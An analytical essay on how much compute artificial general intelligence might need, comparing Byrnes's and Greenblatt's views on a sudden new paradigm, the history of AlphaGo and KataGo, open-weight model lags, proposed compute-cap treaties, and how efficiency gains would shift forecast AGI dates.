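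The grid patterns in the second row come from neural cellular automata, in which each square of a grid changes according to its neighbors. Every sequence follows a different hidden rule, so the model has to infer the rule from context. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues trained a model first on about 160 million tokens of these patterns and then on ordinary text. This worked better than starting with ten times as many tokens of web text, even though the patterns contain no words.

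In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and colleagues found pairs of related documents in a text collection, trained a model to write one from the other, and added its output to the training data. They tested the method on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, using up to a trillion tokens. It gets more out of scarce text, but finding the pairs, training the extra model and generating the new text all take additional compute.

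The game-playing system, EfficientZero V2, goes furthest in that direction. It learns to predict what will happen in a game, tries out moves in its predictions, and reanalyzes old experience as it improves. After two hours of play per game, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games, but it failed badly on some that require long exploration. On one, it scored 100, while the human score was about 70,000.

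Byrnes doesn't think such methods close the gap he cares about. AlphaZero learned board games from some 40 million games against itself. If a later system could learn the rules from 100 real games and simulate the other 39,999,900, it would need far less data but about as much computing. A person replaying a memory is mostly not taking in anything new, so the replay uses part of the same 10^9 seconds.

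The essay's author draws the opposite conclusion from the same results. As developers use up the easy gains, they will increasingly have to use more compute to improve sample efficiency, so training an AGI will probably take at least 1,000 times the compute that the best consumer card can provide. That looks right for the methods measured so far. The largest compute saving in the table is 1.6-fold, which would reduce the compute for the brain-sized language model from 2 × 10^29 FLOP to about 1.3 × 10^29. Matching the lifetime figure would take a 200,000-fold saving.

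## Would the first version of a new paradigm need little compute or a great deal?

Even if a brain-like method could eventually train an AGI with 10^24 FLOP or less, the first version that worked might need far more, because early versions of a technology tend to be wasteful. The compute that a particular version needs is

C = k × C_min

where C_min is the least that a mature form of the method could need, and k is how many times more this version uses. The first AGI arrives when k × C_min falls to what somebody is willing to spend. A company that can put 10^27 FLOP into one run can succeed with a much cruder version than a university group with ten chips. The richest developers should therefore get there first, provided that they are trying the method and that k falls gradually.

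Byrnes expects k to be close to 1 by the time anyone outside the field notices, so his guess of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP applies to the first AGI as well as later ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disagrees in a comment under *Foom & Doom 1*. He imagines an early version that needs about 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. If a lifetime takes 10^24 FLOP, that comes to 10^27 FLOP, which is 50,000 times Byrnes's guess and slightly more than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

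### Why Byrnes expects a sudden arrival

Byrnes believes in a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that can figure out any field on its own. A person can learn to steer a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. He thinks language models lack this core and that developers make up for it with scale and engineering. He answers the objection that somebody would already have found such a profitable idea by pointing to wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin, which he says could also have been invented years earlier.

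Once the new method does anything impressive, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. That would take at most two calendar years, and could take no time at all if a single training run passed both points. He notes that the *AI 2027* scenario, which assumes language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

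His main reason is the simple core itself. He also argues that language models are useful early because they get their abilities by imitating human text, while a brain-like system would have to build its understanding from nothing. He thinks anything that kept such a system from superintelligence would also keep it from using language or doing intellectual work, so most of the difficulty comes before anyone is impressed. He can't think of a bottleneck that would let the method do impressive things but still hold it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he challenges people who expect gradual progress to name one.

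### Greenblatt's replies

Greenblatt suggests the bottleneck may be efficiency. A system might match top experts while using 1,000 times as much compute as a brain, and removing that waste would take a lot of research. He expects that somebody with a large cluster will train a system that automates large parts of AI research, and that this will happen more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

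He doesn't think a simple core implies quick development either. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but today's models took many years to develop. Another participant supposed that the brain relies on 20 separate innovations, each hard to find. Researchers who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive or only about as capable as an unskilled worker.

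Byrnes answered this kind of argument in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Some people think researchers get close to a method's maximum efficiency soon after they start using it. Others expect a long list of improvements that take thousands of person-years and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes holds the first view, and he thinks his estimate of about a tenfold gain in the core algorithm since the transformer supports it, though not strongly. He adds that a method needing very little compute would allow much faster experiments.

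If he is right about the tenfold gain and a new paradigm followed the same course, its first version would need 2 × 10^23 FLOP by his estimate of C_min, or 10^25 FLOP if the mature method needed a full lifetime's 10^24. Both are far below the largest training runs. But the tenfold gain is only what researchers have found so far, and nobody knows how close today's transformers are to their limit.

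Greenblatt and Byrnes also disagree about human data. Greenblatt expects developers to combine a half-finished new method with language models, or to train it on human text with roughly 10^26 FLOP. Either would make the method useful sooner and its arrival more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder learning. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when he says something she doesn't understand, and a device that made her repeat his words would make it harder for her to learn. But Byrnes accepts that learning to predict what Bob would say is helpful. This supports much of Greenblatt's case, because a system that learned to predict people could also draw on the huge existing stock of human text.

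A mixture that does no better than language models doesn't count against Byrnes's claim, because his 0 to 30 person-years of research begin only when the new method does something language models can't. But this also weakens the claim. As language models improve, the starting point moves closer to superintelligence, so less research remains whether or not intelligence has a simple core. If little research remained, that would then be weak evidence of how much compute the method had needed to get that far.

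Greenblatt gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a sudden advance will equal at least two years of progress, perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute. He gives only about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100-class chips will go from unimpressive results to superintelligence within two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI.

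### Evolution built the brain in useful steps

One participant pointed out that evolution keeps only changes that help at the time. It must therefore have built the brain's algorithm from parts that were each useful on their own. Engineers who had found half of those parts should then have a system that partly works.

Another replied that copying a finished machine is different from inventing it. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all ran, but a piece-by-piece copy of a modern one may not run until the last piece is in. Rat brains may already have every important part, so a researcher who understood one might only have to build a bigger version.

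The steam engine reply holds only if researchers copy blindly. They usually test each part as they go, and they can add a new part to a system that already runs. The evolutionary argument has a different weakness. The partial versions that evolution produced were useful for staying alive, which gives good reason to expect partial versions that do something, but much less reason to expect ones that customers would pay for. A machine as clever as a rat would be a great engineering achievement, but it couldn't write an email, so it would seem unimpressive next to a language model.

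Specialists might still notice a rat-level system if it learned from far less experience than a transformer. Comparing the two at several sizes would show the difference, and somebody would probably try a bigger run.

### What happened in Go

Both men cite the board game Go, a well-documented case of a new method surpassing the best humans. Byrnes's analogy is AlphaZero, the self-play system that Jones used for his Hex experiments. Byrnes says that getting such a system to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, and that very little more is then needed to make it strongly superhuman.

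Greenblatt quantifies "very little" using Go. He measures skill in standard deviations among players, placing a skilled player 2 above the median and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 above it. He estimates that a tenfold increase in compute added 2 to 4 standard deviations, so closing the 5.5-deviation gap would take roughly 30 to 300 times more compute.

The estimate comes from a training curve for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's first Go program to learn without human games. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt reads the curve as rising from an Elo rating of about 2,400 at hour 15 to about 4,000 at hour 40. The first rating is roughly that of the thousandth-best human, and the second is somewhat above that of the best. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of games. The gain is 1.9 standard deviations for 2.7 times the training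 time.

The upper end of that reading fits the figures in the original paper. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 36 hours. They rate AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, but that rating comes from a tournament that allowed more thinking time per move than the games used to plot the curve. The text gives no rating for hour 15, so the lower end depends on Greenblatt's reading of the curve by eye.

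Greenblatt himself warns that comparing two moments in one run can make progress look too fast. The network's size was fixed and may have been wrong for the early hours. A second run, with a network twice as deep, played 29 million games instead of 4.9 million, using about 12 times as much self-play compute. It seems to have needed more compute than the first run to reach the same ratings. The hours also exclude preparation, in which the researchers tuned the search using a network from a preliminary run.

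For AI in general, Greenblatt expects only about 1.2 standard deviations from each tenfold increase in compute once systems match top humans. At that rate, the gap of 5.5 takes

10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times more compute.

We can't infer from these ratios how fast a new paradigm would pass through the human range until we know how much compute its first version needs. If a new method reached skilled-human level at 10^27 FLOP, even the Go ratio would put strong superhumanity at 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, far beyond any run so far. If it reached skilled-human level at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the same ratio would put strong superhumanity at 6 × 10^24 FLOP at most, an amount the leading companies could use within days.

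AlphaGo's history is more informative about the order in which versions appear. The programs that beat the European champion in 2015 and Lee Sedol in 2016 both started from human games. So did AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11. Silver and colleagues also trained a network only to predict human moves. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within a day. As Byrnes would expect, imitation helped early but limited how strong the player became. But Master was still superhuman after combining human data with self-play, and Greenblatt predicts that this kind of mixture would come first.

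The first versions also used a great deal of compute for their time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) dates a new class of very large training runs from AlphaGo, with compute two to three orders of magnitude above the earlier trend. It cites an analysis in which GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

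A version that needed much less compute followed fairly quickly. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication, took about 74 GPU-years. KataGo, described in Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), surpassed it with about 1.4, roughly a fiftieth as much. KataGo searched deeply on only a quarter of its turns at first, which let it finish more games with the same compute. It also learned to predict who would own each point of the board at the end, so a lost game showed which region it had misjudged. Some of these techniques are specific to Go, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) cautions that chess may need a different division of compute.

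The compute-heavy version came about two years before the more efficient one, which supports Greenblatt. But one author working with fewer than 30 GPUs found the 50-fold reduction, which looks more like Byrnes's picture of research than thousands of person-years of work. If a new paradigm's k also fell 50-fold every two years, closing the 50,000-fold gap between Greenblatt's and Byrnes's estimates would take about five and a half years.

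Go is a favorable case for both of them. The rules provide a perfect simulator, so a program can play itself millions of times, and every game has a winner. A system learning to run a company has none of these advantages.

### Cheap demonstrations and expensive successes

Other breakthroughs needed much less compute at first. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, needed two GPUs. He added that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, which he reckons is about two of today's. He concludes that proving an idea takes some compute but not the largest amount available, although building the best possible system takes more.

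Sutskever's host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Gundlach and colleagues also found that small tests can greatly understate a method's value.

AlexNet showed that a method was promising, while AlphaGo Zero used the same family of methods to surpass the best humans at Go. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts the difference in training compute at 300,000-fold. By analogy, a few chips might be enough to show that a new paradigm works, while the first AGI built on it would still take a record-sized run. Byrnes's position holds only if the demonstration and the AGI need about the same compute. That is possible if the brain's algorithm is as efficient as he thinks, but neither deep learning nor the transformer developed that way.

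### Would scaling resume where it left off?

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a different prediction in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He thinks leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If scaling stalls, he expects them to spend a few months trying existing alternatives until one works. Progress would then continue from where language models stopped, at the same rate. He says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and "we've already scaled up".

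The part about data centers is convincing if the new method suits the chips inside them and enough capacity is free. An LSTM, which must read text one token at a time, would waste most of a modern cluster, and so might a brain-like method that had to learn from one long stream of experience. Sutskever points out that large AI companies commit a lot of their compute to serving users, which leaves less for research than you would expect from their budgets.

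Alexander's claim about where progress resumes is shakier, because it holds only if the new method matches the old one at roughly the scale where the old one fails. Progress could instead resume well above or below the level where language models stopped. Suppose the new method reaches human level with 10^24 FLOP. A laboratory that had been running language models at 10^27 FLOP could immediately give it 1,000 times the compute it needed, and progress would jump far past that level. In that case, existing data centers would make Byrnes's scenario more abrupt. Or the new method might be promising but immature, with no tuned software and few people who understood it, and spend years below the level language models had reached.

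He could also be wrong about when laboratories switch. They adopted reasoning training in 2024 without giving up on larger models, and GPT-6 Astra later combined the two. Outside the leading laboratories, Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion to try something different, and Sutton, LeCun and Tworek have founded their own companies to pursue alternatives. If one of them succeeds while language models are still improving, the new paradigm will have arrived before a stall. A leading laboratory might still be the first to scale it up, by copying the idea or buying the company.

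### What would favor each side

The clearest support for Greenblatt would be a new kind of system that did some valuable work, but did it badly and was very expensive to train. His case would be stronger still if adding a language model improved the system, or if its developers reported a series of separate twofold efficiency gains over several years. He already counts the huge investment in AI as modest evidence, about two to one, because people who expected a small team in a basement didn't predict it. The investment is less relevant to Byrnes's view, since he accepts that language models are a large industry and expects the surprise to come from somewhere else.

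Byrnes's view is harder to test in advance. He expects the new method to look like an academic niche until shortly before superintelligence, so several quiet years would fit his account as well as Greenblatt's. The best early sign would probably be a small system that developed an ability nobody had shown it. Byrnes's example is Nicaraguan Sign Language, a full grammatical language that children invented without having learned one from adults. A low k would look much more likely if simulated agents, trained on a few chips with no human text, invented a language like that and the same algorithm then learned unrelated skills without redesign. His case would also be stronger if removing any one part of the algorithm made it fail completely, because partial versions would then have produced few results.

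## How would a saving change the money, the chips and the number of developers?

A saving lowers the price of reaching a fixed goal, but the leading developers have rarely stopped once they reached one. If a new method cut the compute for AGI a thousandfold, they could still use all their chips to run more copies of AGI or to train something better. The saving would matter most to developers who couldn't previously afford AGI.

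### Cheaper training has two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a short formula:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, and p is the resulting performance. The function f_h converts dollars into FLOP at current chip prices, and f_a converts FLOP into performance with current algorithms. Both functions improve over time, so a given performance costs less and more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model, so the richest developers can reach higher performance than before (the performance effect).

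OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Instead of spending less, OpenAI went on to train GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million.

If a saving multiplies every developer's effective compute by the same factor, it doesn't change the ratio between rich and poor developers. A company with ten times its rival's budget still has ten times the effective compute. But if the gain grows with the one-third power of compute, as the transformer's roughly did, the richer company's lead widens to 10^(4/3), or about 22 times.

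A performance ceiling would help the followers. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute gives the leaders almost no advantage there. AGI probably isn't a ceiling of this kind, because people would pay for work that is better than human. Pilz and colleagues point out that even if it were, the richest developers could run more copies, or faster ones. Secrecy also favors the leaders: OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's.

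### Spending has risen while followers stay months behind

At ordinary rental prices, GPT-6 Astra's training would cost about $2 billion. An H100 chip rents for about $3 an hour, the price in the nanochat example, and performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in that hour if training uses 40% of its peak speed. Astra's estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP would then take about 650 million chip-hours. This estimate leaves out salaries, experiments and failed runs, though newer chips would be cheaper per FLOP.

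Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) projected that, on current trends, the largest models of 2030 would need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to 80% more AI capital spending for 2026 than in 2025, while the price of a fixed benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year, by Roodman and Bye's estimate. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of this money pays for running models rather than training them.

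DeepSeek is a real example of a roughly tenfold saving. Training DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $8 million at $3 per chip-hour, compared with $93 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, based on the chip-hours in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. Yet DeepSeek still wanted more compute. Its chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was.

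Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give some idea of how fast capabilities spread. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looks up when a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

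At release, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. In more than two years of falling costs, the followers have neither closed the gap nor dropped far back, which is roughly what we would expect from the two effects together. The newsletter Interconnects describes the same pattern, in which open models make a task far cheaper once they can do it, but by then the best closed models are already doing more valuable ones.

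Other measurements give somewhat different lags. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at 4 months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, so public scores probably understate the lag.

Money alone doesn't explain the lag, either. Amazon has the largest capital budget of the four companies, yet its open model trails Moonshot's. Users of an open-weight model also don't have to pay to train it. Even on Moonshot's own service, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

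### Three savings on a $200 billion training run

In the invented example, training AGI by present methods takes 10^29 FLOP, which costs about $200 billion at the rental price above. Suppose the finished AGI costs $10 an hour to run, or about $88,000 a year for one copy working nonstop. The wrapper in the last row cuts the training requirement 100-fold but makes each hour of work 100 times as expensive. That tradeoff is at the favorable end of the 2023 rules of thumb for trading training against inference.

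| | Training compute | Training cost | H100s for a 100-day run | One copy for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | 10^29 FLOP | $200 billion | 29 million | $88,000 |
| 10-fold saving | 10^28 FLOP | $20 billion | 2.9 million | $88,000 |
| 1,000-fold saving | 10^26 FLOP | $200 million | 29,000 | $88,000 |
| Wrapper | 10^27 FLOP | $2 billion | 290,000 | $8.8 million |

Without a saving, probably nobody could build AGI soon. An H100 cost about $31,000 in 2025, so 29 million of them would cost about $900 billion, more than the four companies plan to spend on everything in 2026.

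A 10-fold saving would cut the cost of the chips to about $90 billion. Each of the four could afford that, and so could the American and Chinese governments, but hardly anyone else. The organizations that could train AGI would also be the ones that could use it in bulk, since running about 1.1 million copies would cost $100 billion a year.

A 1,000-fold saving would let many more developers build an AGI, but the number of copies each could run would still depend on its budget. At $200 million, hundreds of companies and most governments could train one. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would pay for fifteen attempts. But a startup with $10 million a year left for running costs could run about 110 copies, while a company spending $100 billion a year could still run 1.1 million. The large company could also spend $20 billion on one training run, 100 times what AGI needed, and would probably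 get a much better system.

The startup would do better if the new method also made the model smaller. If parameters shrank with the square root of training compute, as in the Chinchilla results, a copy would cost about 32 cents an hour to run, and $10 million would pay for about 3,600 copies for a year. The number of copies the big company could run would grow by the same factor.

The wrapper needs a model trained with about as much compute as Astra, which already exists, so any customer with access to it could in principle write the wrapper. But each copy would cost $8.8 million a year to run, so hardly anyone would use one to replace an employee. A budget of $100 billion would pay for about 11,000 copies, and $10 million would pay for one. AGI would exist, but its owners would save it for problems worth $1,000 an hour. If prices fell 13-fold a year, though, the cost would be back to $10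 an hour in under two years.

In every row, the developer could also publish the parameters, or a thief could steal them. After that, only the cost of running the model, not of training it, would limit who has AGI.

### Capping the size of training runs

Regulators like to target training compute because large runs need thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s,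 worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility.

The cap is about 1/900 of Astra's estimated training compute, and is also below DeepSeek-R1's (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP). Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows what scale is dangerous. The chip limit helps enforce the cap, because 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

A fixed compute cap permits more capable models as algorithms improve. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 4 × 10^21 after five years to keep capability constant, and to 1.7 × 10^19 after ten, which one H100 can perform in about half a day. In the invented example, a fixed cap would stop blocking AGI after about ten and a half years at the 3-fold rate, or after five at Ho's guess of a 10-fold yearly improvement.

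Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms too, though they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Besides the steady 3-fold fall, they worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold saving, about two years' progress at once. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and inspectors would check that permitted runs used only approved methods.

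Forethought argues that caps may work better than this suggests. The biggest past improvements helped large runs most, so a cap would slow the 3-fold yearly fall in the compute needed. Forethought estimates that with compute held at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 or 8. At that rate, 1.9-fold a year, the hypothetical cap would last 18 years instead of ten and a half. Progress would be slower still in a period without a discovery like the transformer. Slower progress would also reduce the need to police research.

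Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a compatible view with a model in which investment in compute also contributes to algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute slows algorithmic progress too. The model assumes this link, so their result isn't independent evidence for it.

Forethought's argument is good, but it rests mainly on pretraining loss and may not hold for reasoning training. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that limits on hardware can slow progress without stopping it. Developers under a cap could also distill existing large models, and the compute they need might then fall by much more than 3-fold a year.

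### Letting compute grow while slowing research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends almost the reverse. Ryan Greenblatt co-wrote it with Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In its "Plan A", the United States and China make a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies approach superintelligence slowly, reaching it in 2040. According to Forethought, training runs in the scenario grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035, while the deal slows algorithmic progress.

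This plan has some appeal because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander explains that the two governments would control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them into data centers that both sides can audit. They would then raise a shared limit on capabilities together. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips.

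A run of 10^32 FLOP would cost about $200 trillion at the H100 price used above, more than the world economy produces in a year. The plan therefore depends on computing becoming far cheaper and on AI bringing enormous growth.

Forethought objects that growing compute undermines the attempt to slow research. If an improvement's gain grows with the one-third power of compute, its value rises another 100-fold between 10^26 and 10^32 FLOP, so even a clumsy version would be easy to notice in experiments. Public research reduces the reward for keeping a discovery secret, but it also spreads the discovery to everyone.

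A large saving would also make the deal harder to verify. Suppose the world had 20 million H100s and one country hid 1.5% of them, or 300,000. At 40% of peak speed, they would need about 26 years to complete the hypothetical 10^29 FLOP run. A 10-fold saving would cut that to under three years, and a 1,000-fold saving to about ten days. Alexander agrees that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, deals between countries that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could hide a few supercomputers. He wants the deal to have served its purpose before then.

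### When sixteen chips are enough

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that almost as soon as researchers develop a new paradigm, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. Knowing where every giant data center is and what code it runs would then help only marginally.

At the rental price above, his guess of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP comes to roughly $42,000. A run that size would be twice as large as the threshold for legally required approval, but it could be done in about five weeks on the 16 H100s that the treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring.

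Scher and colleagues agree that their treaty "would not be robust" to a paradigm that needs far less compute, which is another reason they want to restrict research. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who play with toy models and publish the results that he calls the idea a waste of time to discuss. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers trying to replace them, whom he considers the most dangerous, because those researchers can present themselves as the campaigners' allies.

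If Greenblatt is right that an early version of the method would need about 10^27 FLOP, it would exceed a compute cap. The run would cost $2 billion and occupy 290,000 H100s for 100 days. The cap would restrict the method only until it became efficient enough to fit under the limit. In Go, KataGo's developer took about two years to reduce the compute needed 50-fold.

Pilz and colleagues advise governments to watch the largest developers, who will usually encounter dangerous capabilities first, and to build defenses during the delay before others catch up. If AGI followed the recent pattern of open-weight models, defenders would have three to six months. Some dangers, perhaps including engineered diseases, may favor the attacker however long the delay.

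### Why wrappers escape

A rule based on training compute counts the FLOP used to train a model, and a wrapper adds nothing to that count. The adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 would not have counted toward any cap on training runs.

The proposed treaty deliberately lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues write that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already exists, governments would have to control inference too, which would be more invasive, and they give this as one reason for stopping early. Restrictions on research might formally cover wrappers, but a wrapper is ordinary software, and far more people can write one than can design a training algorithm.

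Kokotajlo suggests a different kind of limit in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, which Rodriguez and Cox summarize. A company might have to use 80% of its compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research. Unlike a cap on each run, this would restrict total experimentation. It wouldn't stop customers from using wrappers, though, because a wrapper's calls to the model would count as serving customers.

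Chip monitoring would be more effective against wrappers that need a lot of inference. In the invented case, each copy uses 100 times the usual compute, so anyone who wanted thousands of copies would need a large data center. A single copy would be much harder to notice. No training cap would stop someone who has already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro from continuing to improve a wrapper around it. The limit on unmonitored chips would restrict only how many copies, if any, they could run at home.

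## How far would a saving bring forward the date of AGI?

A saving would bring AGI sooner, because developers' effective compute grows every year and would reach a lower requirement earlier. Growth is now so fast that even a tenfold saving would probably bring the date forward by less than a year. A discovery that removed a barrier could matter far more, but the date would then depend on when somebody made the discovery, which is much harder to forecast.

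### From a saving to a number of years

Let E be the effective compute of the largest training run today, R the effective compute that AGI needs, and r the factor by which effective compute grows each year. In t years the largest run will have an effective compute of E × r^t. Setting that equal to R gives the wait:

t = ln(R/E) / ln r

where ln is the natural logarithm. A one-time gain g multiplies the effective compute of every run by g, which shortens the wait by

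years saved = ln g / ln r

R has dropped out, which is fortunate, since nobody knows it.

The factor r is the yearly growth in training compute multiplied by yearly software progress. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) about 9.4 × 10^26, growth of 3-fold a year. Epoch AI's projection of a 1,000-fold increase from 2025 to 2030 implies 4-fold a year. Software progress at a leading developer could be about 2-fold to 10-fold a year, so r is probably between 6 and 40. Greenblatt equates a 400-fold increase in effective compute with two years of progress, which suggests an r of 20.

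| Yearly growth in effective compute | What would produce it | Years saved by a 10-fold gain | Years saved by a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Software improves 3-fold, runs stop growing | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Runs grow 3-fold, software improves 2-fold | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 12-fold | Runs grow 4-fold, software improves 3-fold | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 40-fold | Runs grow 4-fold, software improves 10-fold | 0.6 | 1.9 |
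| 144-fold | The 12-fold case at twice the pace | 0.5 | 1.4 |

In the last row, two years of growth happen in one, so r is squared. There is some evidence from 2026 that one company is already progressing at about twice its old pace.

A saving brings AGI forward the most when training runs are growing slowly. If investors stopped paying for bigger runs, a discovery that gave a tenfold saving might bring AGI forward by two years, compared with perhaps only seven months during a boom.

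A gain can't save more time than was left before AGI. In the invented example where AGI needs 100 times the largest run so far, the wait is 1.9 years at 12-fold growth a year. A 10-fold gain halves that wait. A 1,000-fold gain removes it, apart from the months needed for the training run, so it saves 1.9 years rather than the 2.8 in the table.

If the gain grows with scale, it also raises r. The transformer's gain rose roughly with the one-third power of compute. If a new method's gain did the same, a 4-fold yearly increase in training compute would have the effect of a 4^(4/3)-fold increase, or about 6.3-fold. With software also improving 3-fold a year, effective compute would grow 19-fold a year instead of 12-fold.

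### Ordinary improvements are already in the forecast

Suppose a forecaster assumes 12-fold growth a year, of which software supplies 3-fold. A laboratory then announces a better optimizer worth a factor of 3, and the forecaster moves AGI forward by ln 3 / ln 12 of a year, or about five months. This counts the optimizer twice, because the 3-fold software growth already includes improvements like it.

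A gain brings the date forward only to the extent that it exceeds the ordinary trend in software progress, taken here as 3-fold a year. If a 10-fold gain replaces one year of that progress, the excess is 10/3 ≈ 3.3, which is worth about six months. If the gain takes researchers two years and there is no other software progress meanwhile, the excess is 10/9 ≈ 1.1, which is worth about two weeks.

The trend can include large discoveries too. Gundlach attributes most of the efficiency gained up to 2023 to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. Extending that trend assumes that the next decade will bring discoveries of similar value, so a successor as good as the transformer might only keep efficiency improving at the same rate.

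Reasoning training made AI progress faster than the earlier trend. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* summarizes an April 2026 analysis that found strong evidence of a recent acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four capability measures. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI forecasts, explains in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, which proved too slow. A forecast fitted to data from 2024 onward already includes the acceleration, so moving its AGI date earlier to account for reasoning models would count the acceleration twice.

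The best-known compute-based forecasts all allow for software progress. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews several. Cotra's 2020 report converted expected algorithmic progress into effective compute and got a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's later model, which added the effect of AI on research, originally gave 2040 and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated growth rates. In the AI Futures Model, software supplies most of the progress toward AGI in most simulations. Subtracting a few years from any of these dates for better algorithms would therefore count software progress twice.

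### How long until the next paradigm?

If present methods face a real barrier, there is no g to put into the formula. The date becomes

date of AGI = date of the discovery + time to develop it

and more compute helps only if it speeds up one of the two.

Scott Alexander estimates the first part in Astral Codex Ten with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something's likely remaining life is proportional to its age. One can derive his figures from a single assumption. Suppose a method leads its field for L years in total, and we ask about its successor at a random moment in that period. If the method is now a years old, the fraction of its reign that has passed, a/L, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The wait will be longer than t if L is greater than a + t, which means that a/L is less than a/(a + t). The probability of that is

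P(wait longer than t) = a / (a + t)

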